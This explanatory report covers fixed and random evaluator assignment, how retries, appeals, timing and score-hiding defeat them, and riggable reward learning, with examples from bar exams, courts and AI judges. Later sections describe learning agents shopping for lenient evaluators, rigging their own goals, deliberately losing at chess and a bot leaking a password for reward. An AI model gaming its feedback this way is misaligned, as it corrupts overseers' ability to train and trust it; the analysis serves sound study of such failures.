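# What fixed and random evaluator assignment guarantee, and how resampling defeats them

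## Evaluators, assignment rules and ways to ask again

Evaluator assignment is the procedure that decides who judges a piece of work. Schools need one to choose which examiner marks an essay, courts to choose which judge hears a case, and AI developers to choose which people or other AI models score the answers of a model in training. The agent is the person, organisation or AI system whose work or goals are being judged. An evaluator is a person or model whose answer scores the agent's work or teaches the agent what people want. The evaluator pool is the set of people and models who could be assigned as evaluators.

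Assignment matters because the members of the pool don't all give the same answer. An agent with some influence over who judges its work can therefore raise its score without doing better work.

### How evaluators differ

Qualified evaluators can disagree widely when the grading rules don't cover a case. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026), three certified examiners graded the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar examination held in early 2026, using the same grading regulation and model answers. One essay received 1, 7 and 8 out of 10. Its writer had reached the right conclusion without citing the statutory provision that decides the point, and the regulation doesn't say how to grade such an answer. One examiner treated the reasoning as unusable, while the other two considered it a good answer with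 a gap. The examiners mostly agreed on the ten answers to the other two questions, where the regulation was clear.

Some disagreement comes from leniency, the stable amount by which one evaluator scores above or below the pool mean, which is the average score the whole pool would give. AI judges also differ in leniency. Across 150 essays in the Thai study, GPT-5.4 Mini's scores averaged 6.39, while the other raters' averages ranged from about 4.6 to 5.1. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), which had 12 AI models grade one another, calls this trait generosity. The models that scored best in that study tended to be harsher graders, but this does not mean that harsh graders are more accurate.

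The examiners differed in more than overall leniency, however. On the 12 uncontested answers, the strict Thai examiner averaged 5.5, only a little below the other two, who averaged 6.1 and 6.3. On the three contested answers, the strict examiner averaged 1.3 and the other two roughly 7. An agent that knew only the examiners' overall averages would badly underestimate how much the choice of examiner mattered for a contested answer.

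Answer noise is the variation in one evaluator's answers to the same question asked again, and it can be large. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) studied AI judges that rule on wargames. Under the method the paper labels "Free", running the same judge a second time changed nearly as many outcomes as switching to another developer's judge, which added only about 2 to 4 points. An agent may therefore be able to get a different answer by asking the same evaluator again.

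Whether evaluator assignment matters depends on how close the candidates are. In *Shopping Companion* (2026), five AI judges put the success rate of a GPT-5 shopping agent anywhere from 58.5% to 66.5%, but all five ranked it first of four agents. One judge ranked the GPT-4o agent above the Qwen3-Max agent and the other four ranked it below, so whoever picks the judge may well determine the order of those two.

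### Learning a goal by asking

So far the evaluator has only scored finished work, but in AI, evaluators also teach. Reward learning is a family of methods in which a system infers its goal from feedback; in older methods, a programmer wrote the goal as a formula. The feedback usually comes from preference queries, which ask which of two items is better, such as two answers or two ways of driving round a corner. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which the system draws two items, selects a teacher (the paper's word for an evaluator), asks which item the teacher prefers, and updates its estimate of the reward to make the teacher's reply more probable. It repeats this until the estimate settles. Each teacher in the model has a known level of reliability, and all of them make more mistakes when the two items are close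 in value.

Under that last assumption, a less reliable teacher can be the more informative one to ask, as Barnett and colleagues show. A perfectly reliable teacher always picks the better item, so the system learns the order but not the size of the gap. When a teacher sometimes picks the worse item, the system can infer from how often this happens that the gap is small. This is a legitimate reason to let a learning system choose its own evaluators. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) builds on it with a system that decides which teacher to ask and when, weighing the cost of each query.

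Both papers assume that the teachers want the same thing and differ only in how reliably they report it. If the teachers want different things, a system that chooses its teacher also chooses what it will be taught.

Common practice mostly ignores who is answering. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train chatbots on people's preferences, annotators compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer tunes the chatbot to score well with that model. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that this procedure assumes pooling annotators' answers recovers the true signal when they disagree. Freedman and colleagues note that three well-known projects treated all feedback as coming from a single teacher, even though their annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

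A pool's mean judgment also depends on who was chosen for the pool. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that when OpenAI recruited annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it tended to turn away those who agreed with its own researchers less than 75% of the time.

### Three assignment rules

The simplest rule is to let the agent choose. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, use the example of a child who will become whatever a parent advises. The mother is certain to say banker and the father is certain to say doctor. If the child knows this and thinks banking the easier life, the child asks the mother. Nothing has been learned, since the child settled the answer by settling whom to ask. (A later section gives the formal name for such a process, riggable.)

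Under fixed assignment, someone chooses the evaluator in advance and the choice does not change. The Thai examination worked this way except for the 15 shared answers. One examiner marked all 50 answers to the first question, another marked all 50 to the second, and so on. Candidates could not switch to a more lenient marker, but each marker's habits affected every candidate's score. The contested essays answered the second question, which happened to go to one of the two more lenient examiners. If the strict examiner had marked them, those candidates would each have scored around five points lower.

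Random assignment draws the evaluator by a lottery that the agent cannot influence. Most of the 94 federal district courts in the United States have plans that assign judges at random, according to U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024). But some plans keep a case in the division where the plaintiff filed it, and some divisions have only one judge, so a plaintiff who files there has picked the judge. Courts call this judge-shopping. This report uses the general term evaluator shopping for choosing or changing evaluators to get a favourable answer.

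### Three things one might want from a judgment

People who defend a lottery or a fixed judge often have different goals, which are easy to confuse. They may want an estimate that is right on average, one that has a small error in the case at hand, or one that the agent cannot steer.

The essay marked 1, 7 and 8 shows that being right on average, having a small error and resisting steering are separate properties. The three marks average 5.3. If the examiner is drawn at random, the candidate cannot steer the result, and many repeated draws would average 5.3. But every single draw misses that average by more than 1.5 points, and the typical miss is nearly three. If the essay always goes to the examiner who gives 7, the mark is 1.7 points too high every time, but this error is smaller than the random draw's typical miss, and the candidate still cannot steer the result. If the candidate chooses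 the examiner, the mark is 8, which is off by 2.7, also slightly less than the random draw's typical miss. The size of the error is therefore a poor test for steering. Its direction is more telling, because steering always moves the mark the way the candidate wants.

Here, "right" means right about the pool of evaluators. In the Thai study, 22 of 26 AI judges roughly agreed with the two milder examiners on the contested essays, and none consistently reproduced the strict reading. Choosing at random among those 26 models would accurately estimate their average judgment, but it would leave out a reading that one of three qualified humans held.

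Courts that assign judges by lot have in effect decided that they care most about preventing parties from steering cases to favorable judges. Samaha (2009), in *Randomization in Adjudication*, finds this strange given courts' other commitments. A judge who decides a case by flipping a coin commits serious misconduct, but because judges differ in competence and ideology, drawing the judge by lot also makes the outcome random in some share of cases. Samaha describes the drawback fairly, but the lottery is meant to keep either side from picking the winner by picking the judge. Accepting the randomness makes sense only if the lottery actually prevents this.

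### Four ways to ask again

An agent can often come back for another judgment. Resampling means obtaining another judgment after, or because of, an unwelcome one. There are four common ways to do this.

In a *retry*, the agent submits the same work, or nearly the same, and gets a fresh judgment. A student unhappy with a score on the SAT, the American college admissions test, can retake it. In *Boe v. Marshall* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama found that lawyers had dropped a case and refiled it in a neighbouring district to escape their assigned judge. Sanctioned lawyers were still fighting that finding on appeal in January 2026, according to Law360's *Carl Charles, et al v. Attorney General, State of Alabama, et al*. Some retries are officially allowed. Many American state courts let a party strike the first judge without giving a reason, as Samaha notes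 in *Random Case Assignment*, an extract from a draft of the same article.

An *appeal* keeps the first judgment in place while someone else looks again. In England, schools can ask an exam board to review the marking of a GCSE, the examination most pupils sit at 16. *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025), from the exams regulator Ofqual, reports 243,150 challenged grades for summer 2025. Of these, 24.1% went up and less than 0.1% went down. When reviewers changed the mark on an individual paper, they lowered it about three times in ten, so generosity alone doesn't explain the difference. The likelier explanation is which grades schools choose to challenge. The most commonly challenged grade was a 3, just below the 4 that pupils need for much further study and skilled work. A pupil just below a boundary gains a grade if the mark rises a little and usually loses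 nothing if it falls. Many of these reviews surely corrected real mistakes, but hardly anyone asks for a review of a mark that is too high, so mistakes in pupils' favour go uncorrected.

*Choice of timing.* A teenager waits until a parent is in a good mood before asking for the car. Unlike in the other routes, the teenager asks only once, but this is still a form of resampling because they skip the moments when they expect a no. Rotations can be defeated in the same way. If a court assigns cases to its judges in a known order, a lawyer who can see whose turn is next can delay filing until the preferred judge is due.

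An agent *discards answers* when it collects several judgments and reports only the ones it likes. College Board's *Sending Scores from SAT Weekend* tells students who have taken the test more than once that they can choose to send only their best score. Colleges receive only the scores that applicants send, though some require all of them, according to College Board's *Can colleges opt out of Score Choice?*. Other colleges select scores themselves by "superscoring". College Board's *What Is an SAT Superscore* explains that these colleges take the best result in each section, even when the results come from different test dates.

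Combining routes makes them stronger. A student who can retake a test but must report every score gains some practice and a second score that everyone can see. If the student can also hide the first score, the college sees the better of two scores and can't tell it from the result of a single attempt. A later section calculates the size of this advantage.

### What has to be settled in advance

Naming the evaluator beforehand or choosing one by lottery settles only who is asked, and does not fully settle that if the agent can choose the pool, as a plaintiff does by deciding where to file. Other rules are needed to settle whether and when the question is asked, how many answers anyone may collect, and which answers count. An agent that controls any one of these can often regain much of the influence that the assignment rule took away. A lottery prevents the agent from choosing its evaluator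 only if the first result stands. If the agent may draw again whenever it dislikes the evaluator or the verdict, it can keep drawing until it gets one it likes.

The Mississippi Supreme Court seems to have reached the same view from experience. Some of the state's courts assigned judges at random and others used a rotation, and Chief Justice Edwin Pittman said that lawyers had abused both. In May 2003 the court adopted rules to close these gaps, described in the Mississippi Administrative Office of Courts' *Supreme Court adopts rules for random assignment of civil cases*. A court with several judges must assign each civil case at random as soon as it is filed, with no discernible pattern, and nobody may know the judge's name before the draw. A lawyer who drops a case and promptly refiles it, with no real change in the parties or claims, risks a finding of wilful violation, with penalties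 ranging from costs to a suspension of up to 30 days.

The rules also send a case back to the judge who would originally have had it if a manoeuvre has already succeeded in moving it. If the court cannot work out who that was, it holds a new draw that excludes the judge who got the case through the manoeuvre.

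## What fixed and random assignment guarantee, and under which conditions

Suppose an essay is worth 60 out of 100, its marker usually gives 8 points more than colleagues do, and today's mark is 3 points below that marker's usual level. The essay gets 65, which is all the organiser (whoever runs the assignment) sees. Averaging repeated marks from the same marker will remove the 3-point error but not the 8-point one. To remove that, the organiser has to ask other markers.

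### The parts of a score

The model behind this example is a sum:

$$X_{ijr} = q_i + L_j + e_{ijr}$$

Here $X_{ijr}$ is the score that evaluator $j$ gives item $i$ when asked for the $r$-th time, $q_i$ is the item's quality, $L_j$ is the evaluator's leniency and $e_{ijr}$ is answer noise. Quality here means only the item's pool mean. Leniency therefore averages zero across the pool, and answer noise averages zero over many repetitions. Their standard deviations (roughly, their typical distances from the average) are $\sigma_L$ for leniency and $\sigma_e$ for noise, and the squares of these are the variances.

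The sum is a simple case of generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement that studies how well one observed score represents the scores that other acceptable examiners, questions or occasions would have produced. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965), in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*, call a person's average over all those acceptable observations the "universe score". When only the evaluator varies, the universe score is the pool mean. Older test theory combined all kinds of error in a single term. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, explains that splitting this term lets an investigator work out which errors more raters would reduce and which would require more questions to reduce.

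AI evaluators fit the same model once we decide what counts as a single evaluator. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on AI ratings of language learners, distinguishes the model doing the rating, the prompt that instructs it, and the run, which is a single call that can be repeated with identical inputs. Differences between runs are answer noise. A new model or a reworded prompt can shift every score, so for assignment it is best to count either one as a different evaluator.

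### Asking again and asking someone else

If the organiser asks a fixed evaluator $j$ for $k$ separate judgments and averages them, the result is $q_i + L_j$ plus the average of $k$ noise terms. Averaging $k$ independent noise terms divides their variance by $k$, but it does not change the leniency $L_j$, which is the same in every judgment. With enough repetitions the organiser learns $q_i + L_j$ very precisely, but this differs from the target unless the evaluator's leniency equals the pool mean. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, a founding paper of survey sampling, calls an estimate biased when its average over repeated samples misses the target in this way.

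Now suppose the organiser draws $m$ evaluators by lottery and asks each of them $k$ times. Before the draw, each evaluator's expected leniency is zero, because every member of the pool is equally likely to come up. The expected average is therefore exactly $q_i$, and the estimate is unbiased. Its variance has two pieces. There are $m$ separate leniencies in the average and $mk$ separate noise terms, which gives

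$$\frac{\sigma_L^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{mk}$$

Suppose leniency and noise each have a standard deviation of 10 points on a 100-point scale. The standard error, which is the square root of the estimate's variance, is the typical size of the estimate's error.

| Who answers | Error from leniency | Error from noise | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random evaluator, asked once | 10 | 10 | 14.1 |
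| One random evaluator, asked five times | 10 | 4.5 | 11.0 |
| Five random evaluators, asked once each | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| Five random evaluators, asked four times each | 4.5 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Twenty random evaluators, asked once each | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Spreading a given number of judgments over more evaluators is always more accurate, unless finding and briefing a new evaluator costs much more than asking an old one again. If the organiser names the one evaluator in advance, the 10 in the second row is no longer random. A marker who is generous by 10 points will be so every time, with noise of 4.5 around that.

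Five answers from one evaluator also look more accurate than they are, because they typically lie close together. An organiser who judges accuracy by their spread will arrive at 4.5 and miss the evaluator's leniency. Sampling theory has a formal version of this problem. Aronow and Samii, in *Variance estimation for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator*, show that an unbiased estimate of the variance generally requires every pair of units to have some known chance of appearing together in the sample. A lottery that picks one evaluator never produces a pair, so its score is unbiased but can't be used to estimate how far off it is likely to be.

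### Small pools, uneven lotteries and strata

The formula above assumes a very large pool. If the pool has $M$ members and the organiser never draws the same one twice, the leniency part is also multiplied by $(M-m)/(M-1)$, the finite-pool correction. For example, three examiners gave the Thai examination essay marks of 1, 7 and 8, which average 5.3. If those marks are free of noise, the mark of one examiner drawn at random estimates that average with a standard error of 3.1. The standard error falls to 1.5 with two examiners and to zero with all three.

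Neyman made the same observation about surveys, that an exhaustive enquiry is perfectly accurate. But he was sampling census records, which don't change between readings, whereas evaluators don't always give the same answer twice. In the 100-point example, noise still leaves an error of 3.2 points when all ten evaluators in the pool answer once each.

Some lotteries give evaluators unequal chances of selection for legitimate reasons, such as a senior judge taking fewer cases. The estimator in Horvitz and Thompson (1952) accounts for this by dividing each answer by its chance of entering the sample, which gives more weight to answers from rarely chosen evaluators. Aronow and Samii state that for the estimator to be unbiased, every evaluator's chance must be known and above zero.

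Suppose a pool has two evaluators, a mild one who would give an essay 80 and a strict one who would give it 40, so the pool mean is 60. If the lottery picks the mild evaluator three times in four, the expected mark is 70. The correction divides each mark by twice the evaluator's chance of selection, which turns the 80 into about 53 and the 40 into 80. The corrected marks average 60 over many draws, but a candidate who drew the strict evaluator now gets a much higher mark than one who drew the mild evaluator. The correction therefore suits averages over many items, while individual verdicts need a lottery that gives each evaluator an equal chance.

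An organiser who knows something about the evaluators can improve on a plain lottery with stratified sampling, which divides the pool into groups and draws at random from each. Suppose half the pool is strict, averaging 8 points below the pool mean, and half is mild, averaging 8 above, with a standard deviation of 6 within each half. Four evaluators drawn from the whole pool give a standard error of 7.1. Two drawn from each half give 5.8, because the gap between the halves no longer affects the result. Neyman showed that stratified sampling stays unbiased however much the members of a stratum vary, provided the sample includes some from every stratum. The best number to draw from each stratum is proportional to its size multiplied by its standard deviation. When the standard deviations are unknown, he advised drawing in proportion to size alone, since a wrong guess can make the error larger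 than that method would.

Picking a balanced panel of evaluators by hand risks matching the pool only in the respects the organiser thought of. Neyman's paper was largely an argument against this kind of selection. Two Italian statisticians, Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani, had chosen 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that together they matched the country on seven known averages. The districts matched satisfactorily on those seven, but often poorly on other characteristics. Neyman granted that hand-picking may sometimes give perfect results, but he attributed these to the investigator's intuition and good luck.

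### What a fixed evaluator does better

So far the lottery has had the better of it, but only because the task was to find the right score for one item. Many decisions need only a comparison. When the same evaluator scores items A and B, the difference between the two scores is

$$(q_A - q_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

and leniency has gone. In the 100-point example, one evaluator who marks both items measures the difference with a standard error of 14.1. If a separate lottery picks a marker for each item, the standard error is 20, because the two markers' leniencies no longer cancel. Gleser and colleagues call the data "matched" when the same judges rate everyone, and Brennan draws the corresponding line between relative error, which affects people's standing against one another, and absolute error, which affects the score itself. The preference queries used to train AI systems go all the way in this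 direction. An annotator who likes nearly everything and one who likes almost nothing can give identical answers when someone asks them which of two responses is better.

An organiser can also measure a fixed evaluator's leniency and subtract it, by having several evaluators mark a shared set of items. Standard statistical models of rating make this correction, but commonly assume that each evaluator is equally severe with everyone. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, an evaluator can be harsher on one subject than on another, the previous subject can influence the next rating, and ratings can change with learning or fatigue over a long session.

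The Thai examination suggests how large the error can otherwise be. A correction calculated from the strict examiner's uncontested answers would have barely reduced the much larger gap on the contested ones.

What the simple model leaves out is disagreement about particular items, often because evaluators value different things. It needs one more term, $D_{ij}$, for how much evaluator $j$ favours item $i$ beyond what general leniency explains. The comparison then becomes

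$$(q_A - q_B) + (D_{Aj} - D_{Bj}) + (e_A - e_B)$$

and the new term does not cancel. If the pool on average puts a cautious answer 5 points above a bold one, and the fixed evaluator's tastes favour bold answers by 12, the bold answer will win by 7 points on average, however often the organiser asks.

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, found disagreement of this kind in their own benchmark. Three Bangla speakers rated how well eight AI systems had captured the emotion of 290 sentences in emojis. The speakers' average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31 out of 5, but this large difference in leniency didn't favor any system because each speaker rated every system on every sentence. However, the speakers also preferred different systems. 19 of the 28 pairs of systems differ by more than chance would explain if only these three speakers' opinions matter, but none do if the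 speakers stand for Bangla speakers in general. Leaving out one speaker changed the top-ranked system in two cases out of three, and Claude 3 Haiku came first with one pair of speakers and last with another.

Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that three annotators could never reach the usual standard of reliability, however many sentences they rated, and that reaching it with the present 290 sentences would take 27 annotators. Even 27 is probably too few, because the calculation assumes that all the spread between the eight systems' averages reflects real differences, when disagreement among three annotators could alone produce that much spread.

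According to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), adding test items to a benchmark with AI judges does not reduce the error that arises when judges favour different systems, and only adding judges does. The same is true in Brennan's example of a writing test with two raters. Going from three essay prompts to six cuts the variance of relative error from 0.09 to 0.055, but the 0.02 that comes from the raters' disagreement about individual writers does not change.

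Treating evaluators as fixed can also make them look more reliable by changing what is being measured. In Brennan's example, the generalizability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when scores are more repeatable, is 0.74 if the prompts and raters stand for many others like them. If the two raters are the only ones of interest, the same data give 0.79. The ratings are no better, but the raters' tastes now count as part of what is being measured instead of as error. That is reasonable when the organiser wants one person's opinion, as when someone trains an assistant for their own use. In a public examination, it would mean defining a good essay as one that this examiner likes.

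### One draw for every item

A fair lottery can still have the drawbacks of a fixed evaluator. Suppose an organiser randomly draws one marker for all 100 essays from a class. Before the draw, every pupil's expected mark is right. Afterwards, the marker's leniency affects all 100 marks equally, so if the marker is 10 points harsh, the class average is 10 points too low. Across possible draws, the standard error of that average is 10 points. Drawing a new marker for each essay would reduce it to 1.4 points, because differences in leniency would largely cancel.

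Neyman compared sampling a few large units to staking £100 on a single bet at even odds, where the gambler wins or loses the whole amount. If the gambler splits the £100 into a hundred bets, he will almost certainly gain or lose no more than £15 or £20. He breaks even on average either way, so knowing that a procedure is unbiased does not show how much its results vary.

The better arrangement depends on how the marks will be used. If a teacher only wants to rank the pupils, one marker for everybody is better, since that marker's leniency affects them all equally. A school comparing its results with another school's should get a more reliable comparison by drawing a marker at random for each essay. If the budget allows, several randomly drawn markers can each mark every essay. With five markers, leniency still doesn't affect the ranking and the error in the class average falls to 4.5, but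 there is five times as much marking to do.

### Four conditions and how each can fail

Random assignment is unbiased if the draw depends on neither the agent nor the item, the first draw is final, every answer counts, and the agent did not choose the pool. We can illustrate what happens when one of these conditions fails with a pool in which half the evaluators score 10 points too high and half score 10 points too low.

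If an agent can bias the random draw so that mild evaluators come up 70% of the time, its expected score rises by 4 points. Drawing five evaluators this way makes the score less variable but doesn't remove the 4-point gain. An agent that knows the evaluators' rota and controls when it submits can get the same advantage without changing the draw. Assignment can also depend on the item without any action by the agent. For example, an exam board that sends its weakest scripts to its strictest markers and its strongest scripts to its mildest markers will exaggerate the gap between the weakest and strongest scripts by 20 points. Even an unbiased draw of evaluators may not be enough if a mark depends on what the evaluator has just read, as Mignemi and colleagues allow. In that case, the order in which evaluators read the work also needs to be random.

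The first draw has to stand because, in this pool, allowing even one redraw after a strict evaluator is drawn raises the average mark by 5 points. A conscientious organiser who replaces an evaluator because the mark looks odd has the same effect if only low marks look odd.

Missing answers can bias the average even if nobody hides them. Suppose strict evaluators read more slowly and half of them miss the deadline. Two thirds of the answers that arrive will come from mild evaluators, and the average will be about 3 points too high. Dropping outliers can also distort the average. If an organiser drops the 1 from marks of 1, 7 and 8, the average rises from 5.3 to 7.5. A median or a trimmed average can be justified, but each estimates something other than the pool mean, and the organiser should choose which measure to use before seeing the marks. The organiser should also fix the number of judgments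 in advance, because otherwise they could keep asking until the average looks satisfactory.

The last condition is that the agent must not control who belongs to the evaluator pool. In *Boundaries of Statistical Inference*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming describes a shopper who judges a container of apples by its top layer, which works if the apples are well mixed but fails if the grocer has put the best ones on top. Deming's remedy is to choose apples by random numbers, so that the sample can include apples from every layer. However, the sample still cannot include apples that the grocer left out of the container, and an agent that controls the pool can leave out evaluators in the same way. The extreme case is a plaintiff who files in a court division with one judge, where random assignment can only pick that judge. Excluding only some of the strict evaluators is harder to detect, because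 those who remain will tend to agree more closely, which makes the scores look more trustworthy to an outsider.

A fixed evaluator needs similar protection. The agent must not be able to influence who gets the job, have that person replaced, or ask the same person several times and keep the highest mark.

The variance formula also holds only if evaluators answer separately. If five evaluators discuss an essay before marking it, their errors may be correlated, and the organiser then has fewer than five independent opinions. Asking one person repeatedly causes the same problem. An examiner who remembers giving an essay 62 will probably give it 62 again, and averaging the two marks then removes no noise.

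### Right about the pool

When all the conditions hold, the average score from many random evaluators approaches the pool mean. If there is a true answer, any gap between it and the pool mean adds the same error to every draw. Suppose a pool overrates long answers by 8 points. Increasing the number of random evaluators from five to a hundred cuts the standard error of their average score from 6.3 to 1.4 points, but the average is still centered on a figure 8 points too high.

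Something like this seems to have happened in the emoji benchmark. Systems that produced more emojis got higher ratings, and emoji count accounted for 79% of the variation between systems. When Sadab and Sakhawat compared only outputs of equal length, Gemini 2.0 Flash moved from sixth place to first. One annotator was responsible for much of the preference for length and another showed no sign of it, so a larger panel might have diluted the effect, but it would have confirmed the preference if most Bangla speakers shared it.

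Statistical analysis cannot determine who belongs in the pool. Brennan imagines one investigator who accepts college instructors with doctorates in English as raters, and another who wants high school teachers. Each can estimate the chosen group's average without bias, but the two averages may differ. According to *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, such an analysis is evidence that scores would carry over to other raters of the same kind, but any claim that the scores measure the right thing needs further evidence.

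If the right answer is known, an organiser can check the pool against it. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) uses 210 short answers written so that each point on a checklist is definitely present or absent. It measures leniency as a judge's total minus the correct total, so an error that every judge shares would show up. The contested Thai essays can't be checked this way, and the average of 1, 7 and 8 is a compromise that none of the three examiners proposed.

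## When the choice of whom to ask changes what an agent learns

An agent that chooses its teacher can change its own goal, like a child who chooses which parent to ask for career advice. Armstrong and colleagues assign rewards to this example in their analysis of agents that learn a goal while pursuing it. A child whose goal turns out to be banking earns a reward of 10, and one whose goal turns out to be medicine earns 1, because banking is the easier career. Each parent always gives a definite answer, and the first answer determines the child's goal.

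### What makes a learning process riggable

A history is everything the agent did and observed, in order. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each complete history, and a learning process $\rho$ takes a complete history and assigns a probability to each candidate reward function. In the career example, the process accepts whatever answer the agent hears, so after "asked the mother, heard banker", the banker function has probability 1. The agent starts with a prior $\xi$, its probabilities for the environments $\mu$ it might be in. Here an environment specifies the answer each parent would give, so there are four.

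A process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone fixes the goal and the agent's history serves only as evidence about the environment. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that gives each environment its own probabilities for the reward functions, such that for every complete history $h_n$

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

Unriggability is a weaker condition. Write $e_\rho(h_n)$ for the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after $h_n$. The process is unriggable if, at every partial history $h_m$, the expected goal

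$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$ (a complete plan of action) that the agent might follow. If some policy changes it, the process is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent that is only discovering a fact can't expect to shift its own beliefs about that fact in a chosen direction.

The career example can fall into any of the three classes, depending on what the child believes before asking.

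| The child's beliefs | Expected goal after asking the mother | Expected goal after asking the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
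| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

When all four pairs are equally likely, the child can't make either career more likely by choosing which parent to ask, but the choice can still change which career the child settles on. Suppose the mother would say banker and the father doctor. The child becomes certain of banking after asking the mother, and of medicine after asking the father. An uninfluenceable process would have to assign this family one fixed goal that matches both results, which no rule $\eta$ can do.

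The parents' authority is the same in all three rows, and only the child's knowledge differs. If the child thinks the mother will say banker with probability $p_M$ and the father with probability $p_F$, choosing the mother over the father is worth $9(p_M - p_F)$. Even a hunch that the probabilities are 60% for the mother and 50% for the father makes the choice worth 0.9. The definition has to hold at every history, including later ones in which the agent has found out who is mild. So if a new agent can choose its evaluators and will learn their habits, the process is riggable from the start, even though the agent knows nothing about them yet.

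A riggable process can look like ordinary learning. The blog post *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of a coin that you can handle for a few minutes, an hour from now. You want to estimate the probability that it will show heads an hour after that. You sensibly start at 50% and plan to update on your last look at the coin. But you can also turn the coin over. If you intend to leave it showing heads, your probability is 50% now even though you already know it will be 100% in an hour. That violates conservation of expected evidence, the principle that your present probability should equal the average of the probabilities you expect to have later.

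A small change in an agent's abilities can make an uninfluenceable learning process influenceable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, a post that Armstrong and colleagues cite, describes a bot that guards the private part of a forum and earns reward for admitting users who know the password. While the bot can only send a message asking for the password, the process is uninfluenceable. Once it can send any message, its best plan is to tell everyone the password and let them all in, even though the test itself hasn't changed. An organiser therefore has to recheck an assignment rule whenever the agent gains a new way to communicate with evaluators.

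### Unriggable processes that an agent can still exploit

Unriggability prevents an agent from shifting the average goal, but the agent can sometimes exploit the process without shifting it. Armstrong and colleagues give a chess example. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can invert the rule so that it earns the reward if the *other* side wins. The chance of getting a goal that favours white is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent inverts the rule and then plays to lose.

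The same thing can happen with evaluator assignment. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a student writes on history or physics. One marker is strict on history and lenient on physics, and the other is the reverse. The school plans to give each topic to the marker who is strict on it. If the student can swap the markers before the toss, each marker is still used half the time, but always for the topic they mark leniently. An audit of how often each marker was used would not reveal the swap.

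The paper proves a partial converse to the rule that uninfluenceable processes are unriggable. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable process, over a large enough set of environments, that gives the same expected goal after every history, so an optimal agent behaves identically under both. But putting a goal beyond the agent's influence doesn't make it sensible. In the career example with four equally likely pairs, when both parents would say banker, the construction sets the goal to "one and a half times banker minus half of doctor", which neither parent would recognise. The chess agent also still loses on purpose, because its behaviour is the same under both processes.

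### How a riggable process leads to a sure loss

An agent in a riggable process may accept a penalty to get the goal it wants, even when the penalty leaves it worse off by the standard of every goal it could end up with. Armstrong and colleagues show this with an example in which the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. They add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career the child ends up with.

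| | Reward if banking is the goal | Reward if medicine is the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better in both columns. But asking the mother makes banking the goal, while asking the father makes medicine the goal. The child therefore compares the 9 in the top row with the 1 in the bottom row and asks the mother. The paper calls this sacrificing reward with certainty, and proves that an agent maximising its expected reward under an unriggable process never does it.

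Not every riggable process causes such a loss with the rewards it happens to have. Without the penalty, the child who asks the mother sacrifices nothing. The paper's theorem is that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its rewards produces a sure loss. A relabelling replaces each candidate reward function with another one and leaves the rest of the process alone. (It must be affine, meaning that a half-and-half mixture of two old functions becomes a half-and-half mixture of the two new ones.)

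The proof constructs the relabelling directly. If a process is riggable, then at some history two actions lead to different expected goals. We can choose new rewards so that the second action gives 1 more than the first under every goal, and set their levels so that the first gives 1 under the goal it leads to while the second gives 0 under the goal it leads to. The agent takes the first action because 1 is more than 0, but under any goal it gets 1 less than the second action would have given. So even if a designer finds that the current rewards cause no harm, the process would still fail with others.

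### What simulated agents did

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas in a gridworld, a simulated board of squares that an agent moves around, here four squares by three. Money lies one square north of the agent and gives a reward of 10 if banking is the goal. A stethoscope lies one square south and gives a reward of 1 if medicine is the goal. The father stands one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east, and the agent asks a parent by entering their square. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent continues to consider the two goals equally likely.

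The standard agent takes its goal from whichever parent it asks first. The counterfactual agent takes as its goal whatever the mother would say, even if it never asks her. The experimenters trained both by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, and repeated each setup 1,000 times. They treated the mother's answer as the correct one.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
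|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

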